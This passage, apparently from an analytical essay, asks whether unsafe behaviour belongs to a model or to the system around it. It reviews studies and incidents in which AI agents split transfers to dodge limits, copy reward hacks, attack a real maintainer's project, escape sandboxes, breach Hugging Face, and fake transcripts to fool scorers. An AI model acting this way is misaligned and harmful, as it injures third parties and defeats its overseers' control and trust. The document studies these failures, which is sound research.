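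Other researchers divide safety work between the model and the deployed system instead of choosing one. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering, which assesses a self-driving car for particular roads and weather, with work on general properties of AI models, such as an ability to evade human control. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining controls on training data, the model's internals and the deployed system, because each fails differently when used alone.

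### Choosing the convenient boundary

If the boundary depends on what we want to explain, people with something to hide can move it by choosing what to explain. The model's developer might define the phenomenon as "writes orders within the limit" and report that everything worked. The company might define it as "splits an order to avoid review", which places the whole problem inside a product it bought from someone else.

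This worry is plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor thought people kept treating safety as a property of models partly because it would be convenient if it were one. Developers could show that a model was safe before releasing it, and it would be fairly clear who was liable if something went wrong. They also noted that developers have good reason to look for faults they can fix in a model, but little reason to build the best possible hacking system around it and discover a danger they can't fix.

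Defenders of the third view can reply that choosing which phenomenon to explain doesn't let anyone choose which parts belong to the mechanism, just as choosing two towns doesn't let anyone choose the distance between them. Once the question is why £1,400 went out unreviewed, the developer can't leave out the model's splitting of the order, and the company can't leave out the approving agent, because experiments can show that both made a difference.

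This is a good answer to the objection that any boundary is acceptable, but it can still be abused. A developer can define the phenomenon as starting at the finished context instead of at the employee's request, which makes the note an input without anyone saying anything false. Even when everyone agrees on the start and the end, the tests give conflicting results for things that stay fixed throughout the run, such as the £500 rule, so people may classify those in whatever way suits them.

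The facts about mechanisms also don't determine which phenomenon deserves an explanation. Some philosophers would limit the choice by recognizing mechanisms only for what a thing is *for*. The receptors on a muscle are for making it contract, so on this view a disease that damages them breaks the mechanism for contraction, but the resulting paralysis has no mechanism of its own. A similar limit would stop people from inventing convenient phenomena, but it would also mean that unreviewed spending has no mechanism of its own, since nobody set up the purchasing system to produce it. That is a serious drawback for anyone who studies unsafe behavior, much of which nobody intended.

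A better safeguard is to compare what an explanation covers with what people were worried about. The finance department complained that £1,400 went out and nobody checked it. If the developer replies with an accurate account of how the model wrote three valid orders, the account may be useful, but it doesn't explain why the money went out unchecked.

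## What happens when only the model or only its surroundings are changed

To stop unreviewed spending, a company could replace the model in its purchasing agent, or keep the model and change the note, the tools or the approving agent. Researchers have run quite a few experiments of both kinds, most of them in 2026.

### The same model with and without tools

One experiment closely resembles the purchasing example. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked two models to move money in a simulated bank. The rules banned transfers over $1,000 and splitting a larger transfer into smaller ones.

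Each request ran in three versions. In the first, the model could only reply in text. In the second, it had a tool that carried out forbidden transfers, and in the third, the tool blocked them. Running 50 requests of each of five types on two models in all three versions gave 1,500 runs. The table shows the share of runs with tools in which the model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
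|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Describes the transfer as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims an administrator's authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama's replies never broke the rules. Mistral's broke them for up to 18% of requests, depending on the type of request, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both models. In one example, the model without tools refused to move $2,000 because of the limit. With the permissive tool, it made two transfers of $1,000, as the purchasing agent did, but without any note about delays.

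A model without tools can't make any transfers, including forbidden ones, whatever its tendencies, so comparing it with a model that has tools isn't an entirely fair test. It would be fairer to have the text-only model write out the transfers it would submit and count how many break the rules.

Yu and colleagues also compared attempted violations with completed ones. On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of runs with the blocking tool and completed them in 41% of runs with the permissive one. The researchers conclude that counting only completed violations hides many attempts, which is true in general because blocking a transfer protects the money without changing the model. But the two figures come from separate runs, and the permissive tool blocked nothing. The prompts were the same and the researchers had turned off randomness, so the model's first tool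 call should have been the same with both tools. In the $2,000 example, though, the model requested a single transfer of $2,000 with the blocking tool and made a different first call with the permissive one. Something besides the blocking seems to have differed, which makes the gap between 82% and 41% hard to interpret.

### The same model with and without a teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) kept the models fixed and varied what they could read about other agents' work. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each model session as one agent. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. They were instructed not to write code just to pass the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. In the team versions, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code,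 which usually labeled code that passed the tests as accepted.

The model gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of runs when working alone. Vaid traced a higher rate in teams to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When their instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without it.

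A single accepted cheat in the record had a larger effect. Vaid found that gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%. The rate for gpt-5.6-luna rose from 44% with an empty record to 96%, and the rate for gpt-5.6-terra rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs with an accepted cheat in the record.

Vaid also put an AI reviewer between the cheat and the next agent, much like the approving agent in the purchasing example. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

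Another pair of experiments varied memory. Agents solved one problem with a record that showed an accepted cheat, then moved on to a second problem with an empty record. When both problems were in the same conversation, 70% of these agents cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. The notes mostly didn't carry the tendency to cheat forward, but notes can do so in other cases, as Liang and colleagues found with memory from harmless sessions, so what an agent writes down probably matters a great deal.

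Vaid trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to detect a statement that cheating was allowed. A score of 0 corresponded to working alone and 1 to being told that cheating was allowed. Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, while those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, though the margins of error overlap. This fits the narrow view's claim that a record can affect a model only by changing its activations. It doesn't show that these activations caused the cheating, because Vaid read them but didn't edit them.

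### Different models in the same tests

The security company Gray Swan changes the model instead. Its public safety tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks when run as agents in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a shared file store. It deletes a large file that another team is still using and finishes without reporting the deletion.

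OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

These results favor the narrow view, at least for the tendency to cheat. A nearly eighty-fold difference between models on the same scenarios is a good reason to look inside the models, and it would matter to a company choosing one. But a test that gives every model the same scenarios can't measure how much the rates would change in other surroundings. For example, Vaid's gpt-4.1 would have looked fairly safe if tested only with an empty record.

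### The July 2026 incident and its replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a serious incident in July 2026 during a cybersecurity exercise. Agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those 10, in 43 runs.

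In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, tampering with software that its target might use. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

The system's memory also contributed. When the context grew too long, the scaffold replaced the history with a summary that used words like "persona" for real people, as if they were characters in the exercise.

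In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They first replaced the misleading words in the summary with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. A simulator without internet access produced all the tool results. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model.

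Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They find those three runs concerning, which seems right, but a few lines in a stored summary had cut the rate from 100% to 12%. The replays support the narrow view in one respect, because the model still attacked after the researchers removed the misleading words and added a lot of contrary evidence. They also show that the right change to the surroundings could prevent most of the attacks.

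Changing only the model also changed the outcome. Given the same summaries, Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but the other models in the main comparison often did. Across ten models, the attack continued in 42% of runs.

#### What the model answered when asked

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave the models the edited summaries and asked about the attack instead of letting them resume the task. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when it resumed the task from the same kind of summary. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that it would do harm. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed a gap between their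 answers and their actions.

The researchers suspect that the model's training to avoid harm carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They also call its behavior a form of motivated reasoning, because its bad arguments always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files.

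The same network produced the answers and the attack, but the task in its context and what happened to its output were different. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a model's answers are a poor guide to an agent's behavior, because agents receive different inputs, can do more things and interact with their environment over many steps. An auditor who only asked Mythos 5 about the attack could easily have concluded that it wouldn't carry one out.

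#### Whether newer models are safer

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios to see how far the problem extended. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. The rate was 8% for Opus 4.8, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 tried this much less often.

By contrast, the figure for OpenAI's models rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the same trend.

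Even the improvement in Anthropic's models is hard to interpret. Anthropic found less biased reasoning in its later models and thinks changes in training may explain this. But those models also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, except for Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. If a model holds back only when it suspects such a test, its low rate depends on the test as well as on the model. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it took them to be real. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so its result of zero may partly reflect a lack of opportunity.

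GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack in the new scenarios, yet both often continued the one that Mythos 5 had started. The two measures differ, because preparing for an attack counts as continuing one. Still, a record of an attack already under way seems able to influence even a model that would rarely carry one out from the beginning, much as a record of cheating did in Vaid's experiments.

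### When neither part has a share of its own

It is tempting to ask how much of a risk comes from the model and how much from its surroundings. Sometimes that question has no answer. Suppose a company can choose between two models for its purchasing agent, with or without the note about delays, and these are the rates of unreviewed spending on large requests:

| | Without the note | With the note |
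|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 2% |
| Model B | 2% | 40% |

If a company starts with model A and no note, adding the note has no effect. Switching to model B then raises the rate by 38 percentage points, so the model seems to be entirely to blame. A company that makes the same changes in the opposite order ends up with the same system but will blame the note.

Statisticians call this an *interaction*. The note adds 38 points with model B and nothing with model A, so the interaction is

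(40 − 2) − (2 − 2) = 38 points,

which is the entire increase. One could split it evenly and assign 19 points to each, but that would only be a bookkeeping rule. If a bank vault opens only with two keys, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the opening each key did.

Assigning each factor a share of the effect makes sense when the separate effects add together. If the rates were 2% with neither factor, 10% with model B alone, 32% with the note alone and 40% with both, model B would add 8 points and the note 30, regardless of which was introduced first.

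Vaid's results are much closer to the table. Replacing gpt-4.1 with Claude Opus 5.5 would prevent about 9 cheats per 100 runs when the record contains no accepted cheat, and about 86 when it contains one.

Scaffolds can even have opposite effects on different models. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how often agents damage correct work after someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. No scaffold was safest for every model. Grok-4.5 damaged correct work in 27.3% of cases under one scaffold and 43.1% under another. Switching away from the first scaffold lowered MiniMax-M3's rate by about 7 to 12 points, while GPT-5.6-Sol's rate stayed between 47.9% and 49.9% under every scaffold.

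Scientific agents show a similar pattern. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) sent the same harmful requests to models on their own and inside five scaffolds. One scaffold, DrugAgent, raised compliance by as much as 70 points, to 72%, while another, STELLA, didn't raise it for any of the four models. An automated attacker that kept rewording the requests succeeded only 2% of the time against GPT-5.5 alone, but 38% to 60% of the time against GPT-5.5 inside a scaffold.

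Averaging over models can hide how much a scaffold affects a particular model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models under five scaffolds on banking rules, with 156 cases for each combination. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds differed little, with 87.3% to 92.1% of cases handled correctly. But one model, qwen3.8-flash-next, ranked first with a scaffold that added a reviewer (93.6%) and last with one that made it search for the bank's policy (82.1%). For another model, the scaffold made no detectable difference. The test for an interaction between model and scaffold fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.07), so the evidence that scaffolds affect models differently is suggestive rather than conclusive.

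Some changes to the prompt reduce unsafe behavior in most models. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on 1,072 scenarios, once with a message that trusted the agent to work independently and once with a safety warning. Agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs overall, and the warning reduced most kinds of risk. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that stricter instructions reduced cheating on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models, although cheating increased in four of them.

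### Why a large effect doesn't locate the mechanism

The size of an effect depends on which alternatives the researchers compare. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 19 coding agents on 500 tasks. Two agents with the same model but different scaffolds both succeeded or both failed on 85–93% of tasks, compared with 47–88% for two agents with the same scaffold but different models. The paper concludes that the model matters most. But *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) found that the kinds of actions coding agents took differed greatly between scaffolds running the same model.

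Both can be right, because the model or the scaffold will appear to matter more depending on which one a study varies more. We can't tell from either result where a mechanism ends. An outside cause, like the balloon's radiator, can have a large effect, and an essential part will show no effect if the experiment never varies it.

Swapping a whole component also doesn't show which of its activities matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared six models answering directly and through three scaffolds, and it attributes the effects only to each scaffold as a package, including its built-in prompts. Swapping the model changes even more at once, since a new model can differ from the old one in thousands of ways. To find out which activities matter, researchers have to change them one at a time, under conditions like those philosophers have proposed for telling a mechanism's parts from outside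 causes.

Sometimes much of the measured effect comes from how a violation is defined. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tested one model on 40 tasks, for 357 runs in total. It recorded violations in every run of the research and communication tasks, but in only 3–4% of the system administration and debugging runs. However, the labels depended mainly on which tools and files the agent had used, and the classifier couldn't check whether an email contained confidential data. An agent that read a sensitive file and then sent a harmless summary could therefore count as having leaked it.

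The narrow view can explain many of the experiments that change only the surroundings, because a cheat in an agent's record is an input to its model. Vaid's largest experiment is harder to explain that way. It placed 256 agents in a network where each could see its six neighbors' code from the previous round, and one planted agent cheated every time. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The phenomenon here is the spread of cheating, and the shared code is an intermediate step in it, because each agent's output changed what its neighbors read, which changed their output. An explanation of the spread has to include the connections between agents, even though the tendency to copy a cheat belongs to the model.

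## Whether persistent deception and resource acquisition can belong to a system

Cheating spread through the connections in Vaid's network of agents, but safety researchers worry even more about two other behaviors. *Resource acquisition* means gathering money, access or computing power beyond what a task needs. *Persistent deception* means keeping someone misled over a long period. Whether these behaviors can belong to a system rather than to a model within it depends partly on what "belong" means. It is natural to look for them inside a model because both sound like the work of a single schemer.

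### Sums, relations and organization

A sack of potatoes weighs ten kilograms because the weights of the potatoes add up to ten. The weight belongs to the sack as the sum of its parts' weights.

An elevator with a limit of eight people is overcrowded when it holds nine. No single passenger is overcrowded, and the same nine people would not overcrowd an elevator with a higher limit. Overcrowding is a relation between the group and a rule. Other relations hold among the parts themselves, as when two clocks in a room show different times.

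When villagers form a line to pass buckets of water from a river to a burning barn, any of them can leave if a neighbor steps in, and after an hour the line may consist of entirely different people. But if the same people wander around the field with the same buckets instead of passing them along, the barn burns down. Delivering the water belongs to the line as a whole because it depends on how the villagers are organized.

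The philosopher Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions that a property must meet to be a mere sum.

| Condition | What it requires | Something that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrangement | Moving the parts around, or swapping them for equivalent ones, changes nothing | The stability of a pile of rocks |
| Size | Adding or removing parts changes only the amount | Nuclear fuel, where one more piece can start a chain reaction |
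| Regrouping | Taking the system apart and putting it back together in different groups changes nothing | Three orders of £480, £480 and £440 escaping review, because a single order for £1,400 would go to a person |
| No interaction | The parts neither help nor hinder each other | Hemoglobin, whose four subunits handle oxygen more efficiently together than apart |

The orders are an addition to Wimsatt's examples. Escaping review isn't a mere sum, unlike the £1,400 total, which the three amounts add up to in any order or grouping.

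Mass meets all four conditions, but few other properties do. Some others seem to meet them only because nobody has tried rearranging the parts. If three ideal amplifiers connected in series multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5, the signal ends up 30 times stronger whatever their order. Wimsatt points out that this holds only while they stay in series, and that with real amplifiers the order matters even then.

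Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, uses *emergent* in a modest sense, for any property that depends on how the parts are organized. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, illustrate this sense with two stacked toothpicks, which can catapult a raisin although neither can do so alone. The parts and their arrangement explain the catapult completely. Similarly, one can say that a group of agents acquired resources without supposing that the group has a mind.

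People easily mistake relations for properties of a part. Wimsatt's example is biological fitness, which people often attribute to an organism although it is a relation between the organism and its environment. "Unauthorized" also describes a relation, since whether a password is a problem depends on whether its owner or someone else has it.

A property that belongs to a system through organization should survive replacing the parts but disappear when the same parts lose their connections. Surviving replacement doesn't by itself show organization, because a sack of potatoes keeps its weight when someone swaps one potato for another just as heavy.

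### The message board at OpenAI

An incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows how these distinctions apply. The company described it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also studied the agents' messages and reasoning. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

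OpenAI trains and tests agents in virtual computers that are supposed to be isolated. Many of the agents shared one connection to the outside, an internal service for installing software. On May 12, 2026, an agent in training left a note on the service asking other agents to upload a file it needed but couldn't get. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. According to OpenAI, exchanges like this often grew out of external memory. One agent wrote something down for its own use, and another found it and inferred that it could use the service to collaborate.

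In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents had a new board running by the next day.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a secret string, the *flag*, as proof. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some tasks are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

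Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's scorer didn't do this, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks, but they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

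The agents' search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main board by July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

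| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Left and found notes asking for files | |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took control of the software service | After an alert, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found the board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
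| July 4–6 | Overloaded the service | OpenAI investigated, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt the service |
| July 8–13 | Built a new board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13 and disclosed a breach on July 16 |
| July 19–20 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to link its agents to the breach the next day and stop the tests |

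According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. Some staff had seen the board in May and June, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't recognize its significance. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses on agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### Shared work and borrowed goals

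About ten hours after the new board started, an agent with the same task as the board's founder introduced itself. It had a much larger budget left, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over. The successor then gave out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the board's total while it was active. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

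Some agents looked for credentials, some worked on getting further into Hugging Face's systems, and a few coordinated the others. They also adopted one another's goals. One agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorized it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and went ahead.

Some agents gave up their own chances of success for the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their tasks. An agent's run ended once it submitted an answer, so no agent could watch its own scoring. Several therefore left behind programs that would report to the board when scoring began, and one of these reports revealed part of the command that started the scorer. The agent that had set up that program was no longer running by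 then, so only other agents could use this information.

Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer, 66 as seeking credentials or infrastructure of general use, and 21 as trying to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. Still, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging, far more than they needed to retrieve a flag from one test program.

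Some of what the group acquired was just the total of what each agent acquired. If 50 agents each download a dataset, the group has 50 datasets. The deeper access was more than a total because it depended on which agent found what and in what order. One agent found working credentials and posted them. The same agent later found a first way into Hugging Face's systems, others reproduced it, and another agent got further. Separately, these steps would have achieved much less. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones in its wider cheating projects that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

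The acquisition was a safety problem because of how it related to rules and tasks. Counting credentials wouldn't reveal the problem, since a security team might properly hold just as many.

### Agents that refused or got in the way

OpenAI describes the agents as a collective but not "a perfectly coherent intelligence." Some agents read the board, judged the attack to be unethical and left. Some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. One agent kept up its attack but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Another suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited the others to consent or veto. It dropped the idea after one agent vetoed the email as social engineering.

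The agents also got in each other's way. One agent's programs blocked other agents' work, and that agent ignored their requests to pause. Another agent gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took the silence as permission. At least one agent impersonated another by accident.

This is good evidence against a single collective agent with one plan, but weaker evidence against organization. Companies also have employees who refuse orders or duplicate each other's work. The vetoed email shows dissent, but also a board rule working as intended. Refusal was also rare. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. However, Wijk and colleagues warn that GPT-5.6 Sol did much of their reading for them and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

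The group's organization did survive some replacements. The founder's successor carried on its projects. When a shared file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was silent, a teammate followed precedent by announcing a countdown, waiting for objections and restoring the file. The first agent thanked its teammate when it came back. After July 13, a later group of agents found the board and adopted its method of signing messages.

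Most of these replacements were copies of the same model, though, so they are weaker evidence that the behavior belongs to the system than a replacement by a different model is. On July 19, agents running on another internal model, with different later training, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the software service. The access could therefore pass to agents running on a different model from the one that first obtained it. But these agents could benefit from the material they found without joining any organization or shared effort.

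It is harder to say what would have happened if the same agents had lost their connections to each other. The attack dwindled after many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, but this removed the agents as well as their connections. A better experiment would keep all the agents running and block only the board.

### What came from training

OpenAI traces much of the behavior to how it trained the model. It teaches some agents to work together using an official tool, and it thinks the improvised message boards generalized from that. Over one training run that contributed to the main research model, probing of the surrounding computer systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication both became more common. Training sometimes rewarded this. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program from scratch broke into where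 the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

Wiping the board was the nearest thing in the incident to a controlled comparison, because OpenAI removed the notes but kept the model. The behavior came back almost as soon as testing resumed, which suggests that it came from the model rather than the notes. The research model had also trained while the first board existed, so the tendency to use such a board was probably already in its parameters.

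A second comparison suggests that the model's surroundings matter. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and system prompt that OpenAI uses in its products. The model and its surroundings need not each have a fixed share of the blame, just as the choice of model and the note about delays need not in the purchasing example.

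The training history also makes the boundary harder to draw. The first board affected what agents did during training, training rewarded some of that behavior, and the resulting model later built the second board. Although the model's parameters are fixed over a few days, they are among the things that changed over the two months.

### Three answers about the acquired access

The narrow view explains well why an individual agent joined. The board's messages entered its context, and its model had a strong tendency to cooperate with peers and keep working on impossible tasks. Most of the agents active on the board during the main attack took part in it, as we would expect if copies of one model share a disposition. Many had also started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board.

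The narrow view has more trouble explaining the access that the group gained. No agent's activations contained the whole route from the first request for help to control of Hugging Face's systems. A defender could describe hundreds of separate mechanisms and count the messages linking them as outside causes. But the messages arose during the run in response to what agents were doing, and they changed what other agents did next. The tests that philosophers have proposed for telling parts from causes would therefore count the messages as parts of the mechanism, so the wide view explains the access better.

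If the boundary depends on the phenomenon, both can be right, and the choice of dates matters a lot. An agent's model mostly explains why it joined on July 11. An explanation of how the group got into Hugging Face also has to include the board and the division of labor. An explanation of why agents could keep acquiring access from May to July has to include OpenAI's training process and the on-call staff who let the test continue in June.

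*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper with no experiments, argues that models can each be aligned, or behave as intended, and still fail together. It defines an emergent systemic risk as one that comes from the structure of interaction, makes the system less safe and can't be observed by testing a single model. The purchasing example, in which every step passes its own check, fits this definition much better than the OpenAI incident. The incident doesn't fit well because the agents were already misbehaving individually and a test of one model can detect part of the tendency.

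So resource acquisition can belong to a system, in the sense that a group can obtain and keep access that no member could have obtained alone. The model's behavior is still part of the cause, because agents that stopped when they found a task impossible would have had little use for a message board.

### What has to persist in persistent deception

Persistent deception involves a false or misleading account, someone who relies on it, and something that keeps the account in place when a question or new evidence threatens it. A typo on a form can last for years without being deception. For an agent, whatever keeps the account in place has to work across sessions.

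Suppose the purchasing agent's log records that the approving agent approved three orders. At the end of the month, the scaffold has the model summarize the log as "all equipment purchases reviewed." In June, someone in finance asks whether a person looked at the £1,400 purchase. The model reads the summary and answers yes. An auditor gets the same answer in August. By September the company has switched to a new model, which also answers yes.

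A false account can persist in memory even when no single call is meant to mislead anyone. The summary was careless, and each later answer accurately reports what is in memory. An auditor searching the model's activations for signs of lying might therefore find none.

Many people would reasonably call this a lasting mistake rather than deception, because deceiving someone normally requires intending to mislead them. If the first summary had been a deliberate lie, there would have been an intention to mislead when it was written, but the later calls would repeat the falsehood without that intention.

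Biologists use a looser notion of deception. A hoverfly intends nothing, but its wasp-like stripes have persisted over generations partly because they mislead birds, which tend to leave it alone. Something similar could happen to notes if the scaffold keeps only those from sessions that ended without complaints. A note falsely marked "reviewed" avoids the awkward questions that "no person has checked this" would raise. After a few months, the false notes would outnumber the true ones because they prevent those questions.

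In that case it seems fair to say that the system deceives the company. The deception would continue if the company replaced the model, but it would fade if an engineer changed how the scaffold selects notes, so it would belong to the system because of how its parts are organized. This is a thought experiment, however, and a company could prevent the deception fairly easily by keeping the original log.

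Deception can also be a mismatch between what true statements cover and what a reader thinks they cover. Finance's monthly report of orders over £500 may be entirely correct, but it will mislead a manager who reads it as a list of all significant spending.

### Evidence on falsehoods carried by memory

Agents in the OpenAI incident attempted plenty of deception, nearly all of it aimed at the automated scorer. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares the agents to students who steal an answer key, then try to find and replace surveillance footage that could expose them. A few agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to the malicious material they uploaded to Hugging Face, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs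 of reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans.

The two published accounts differ on how far the tampering got. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found faked outputs in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, all in small and obvious tests. Both could be true if the transcripts came from other logs.

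Agents used the board to share their tampering tools. One agent posted a working method on July 9, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had used such techniques. A method of deceiving can therefore spread through shared files and outlast the agent that posted it. But this was deception by many individual agents using shared tools. They generally aimed explicitly to fool the scorer, and none is known to have kept up a false story over several sessions.

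In the incident, a false belief about the scorer persisted even though no agent was lying. The founder passed it on to its successor as an established fact, and it then shaped the work of hundreds of agents for days. Another agent claimed that the virtual computers reset on a regular schedule and predicted the next reset, but others quickly corrected it when the prediction failed. The error about the scorer probably lasted longer because agents couldn't check it without submitting an answer and ending their own run, whereas they could check the reset prediction by waiting.

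Two other cases from 2026 are similar. The clean-up note in Liang and colleagues' example misstated what the user wanted, although nobody meant to deceive. The stored summary in the UK AI Security Institute's July incident also misleadingly called real people "personas."

Goals seem to carry over less reliably, at least in Vaid's experiments, where an agent's notes mostly didn't pass on its tendency to cheat. Cheating on a test is also simpler than keeping up a story, which requires later sessions to give new answers that fit the old ones.

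These experiments provide only thin evidence about persistent deception. They show that mistakes, misleading descriptions and methods can pass through memory, but none tested whether an agent would keep defending a false account in later sessions when a person questioned it.

A direct test would start with a session that leaves a false note in memory, then question the agent in later sessions while showing it evidence that the note is wrong. Without that evidence, the test would measure only whether models believe what they read. Researchers could repeat the test with the note deleted, and again with a different model reading the note. If the false account disappears when the note is deleted but persists when the model is changed, memory sustains it. If the original model repeats the account with an empty memory, the model must be doing more than copying the note.

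## Whether collusion can be found inside individual agents

The purchasing agent and the approving agent made no deal to get large orders past the finance department, so whether they *colluded* depends on whether the word means an agreement or a result. If they had made a deal, the company's records might look exactly the same, with three orders, three approvals and £1,400 gone.

### Agreements, strategies and outcomes

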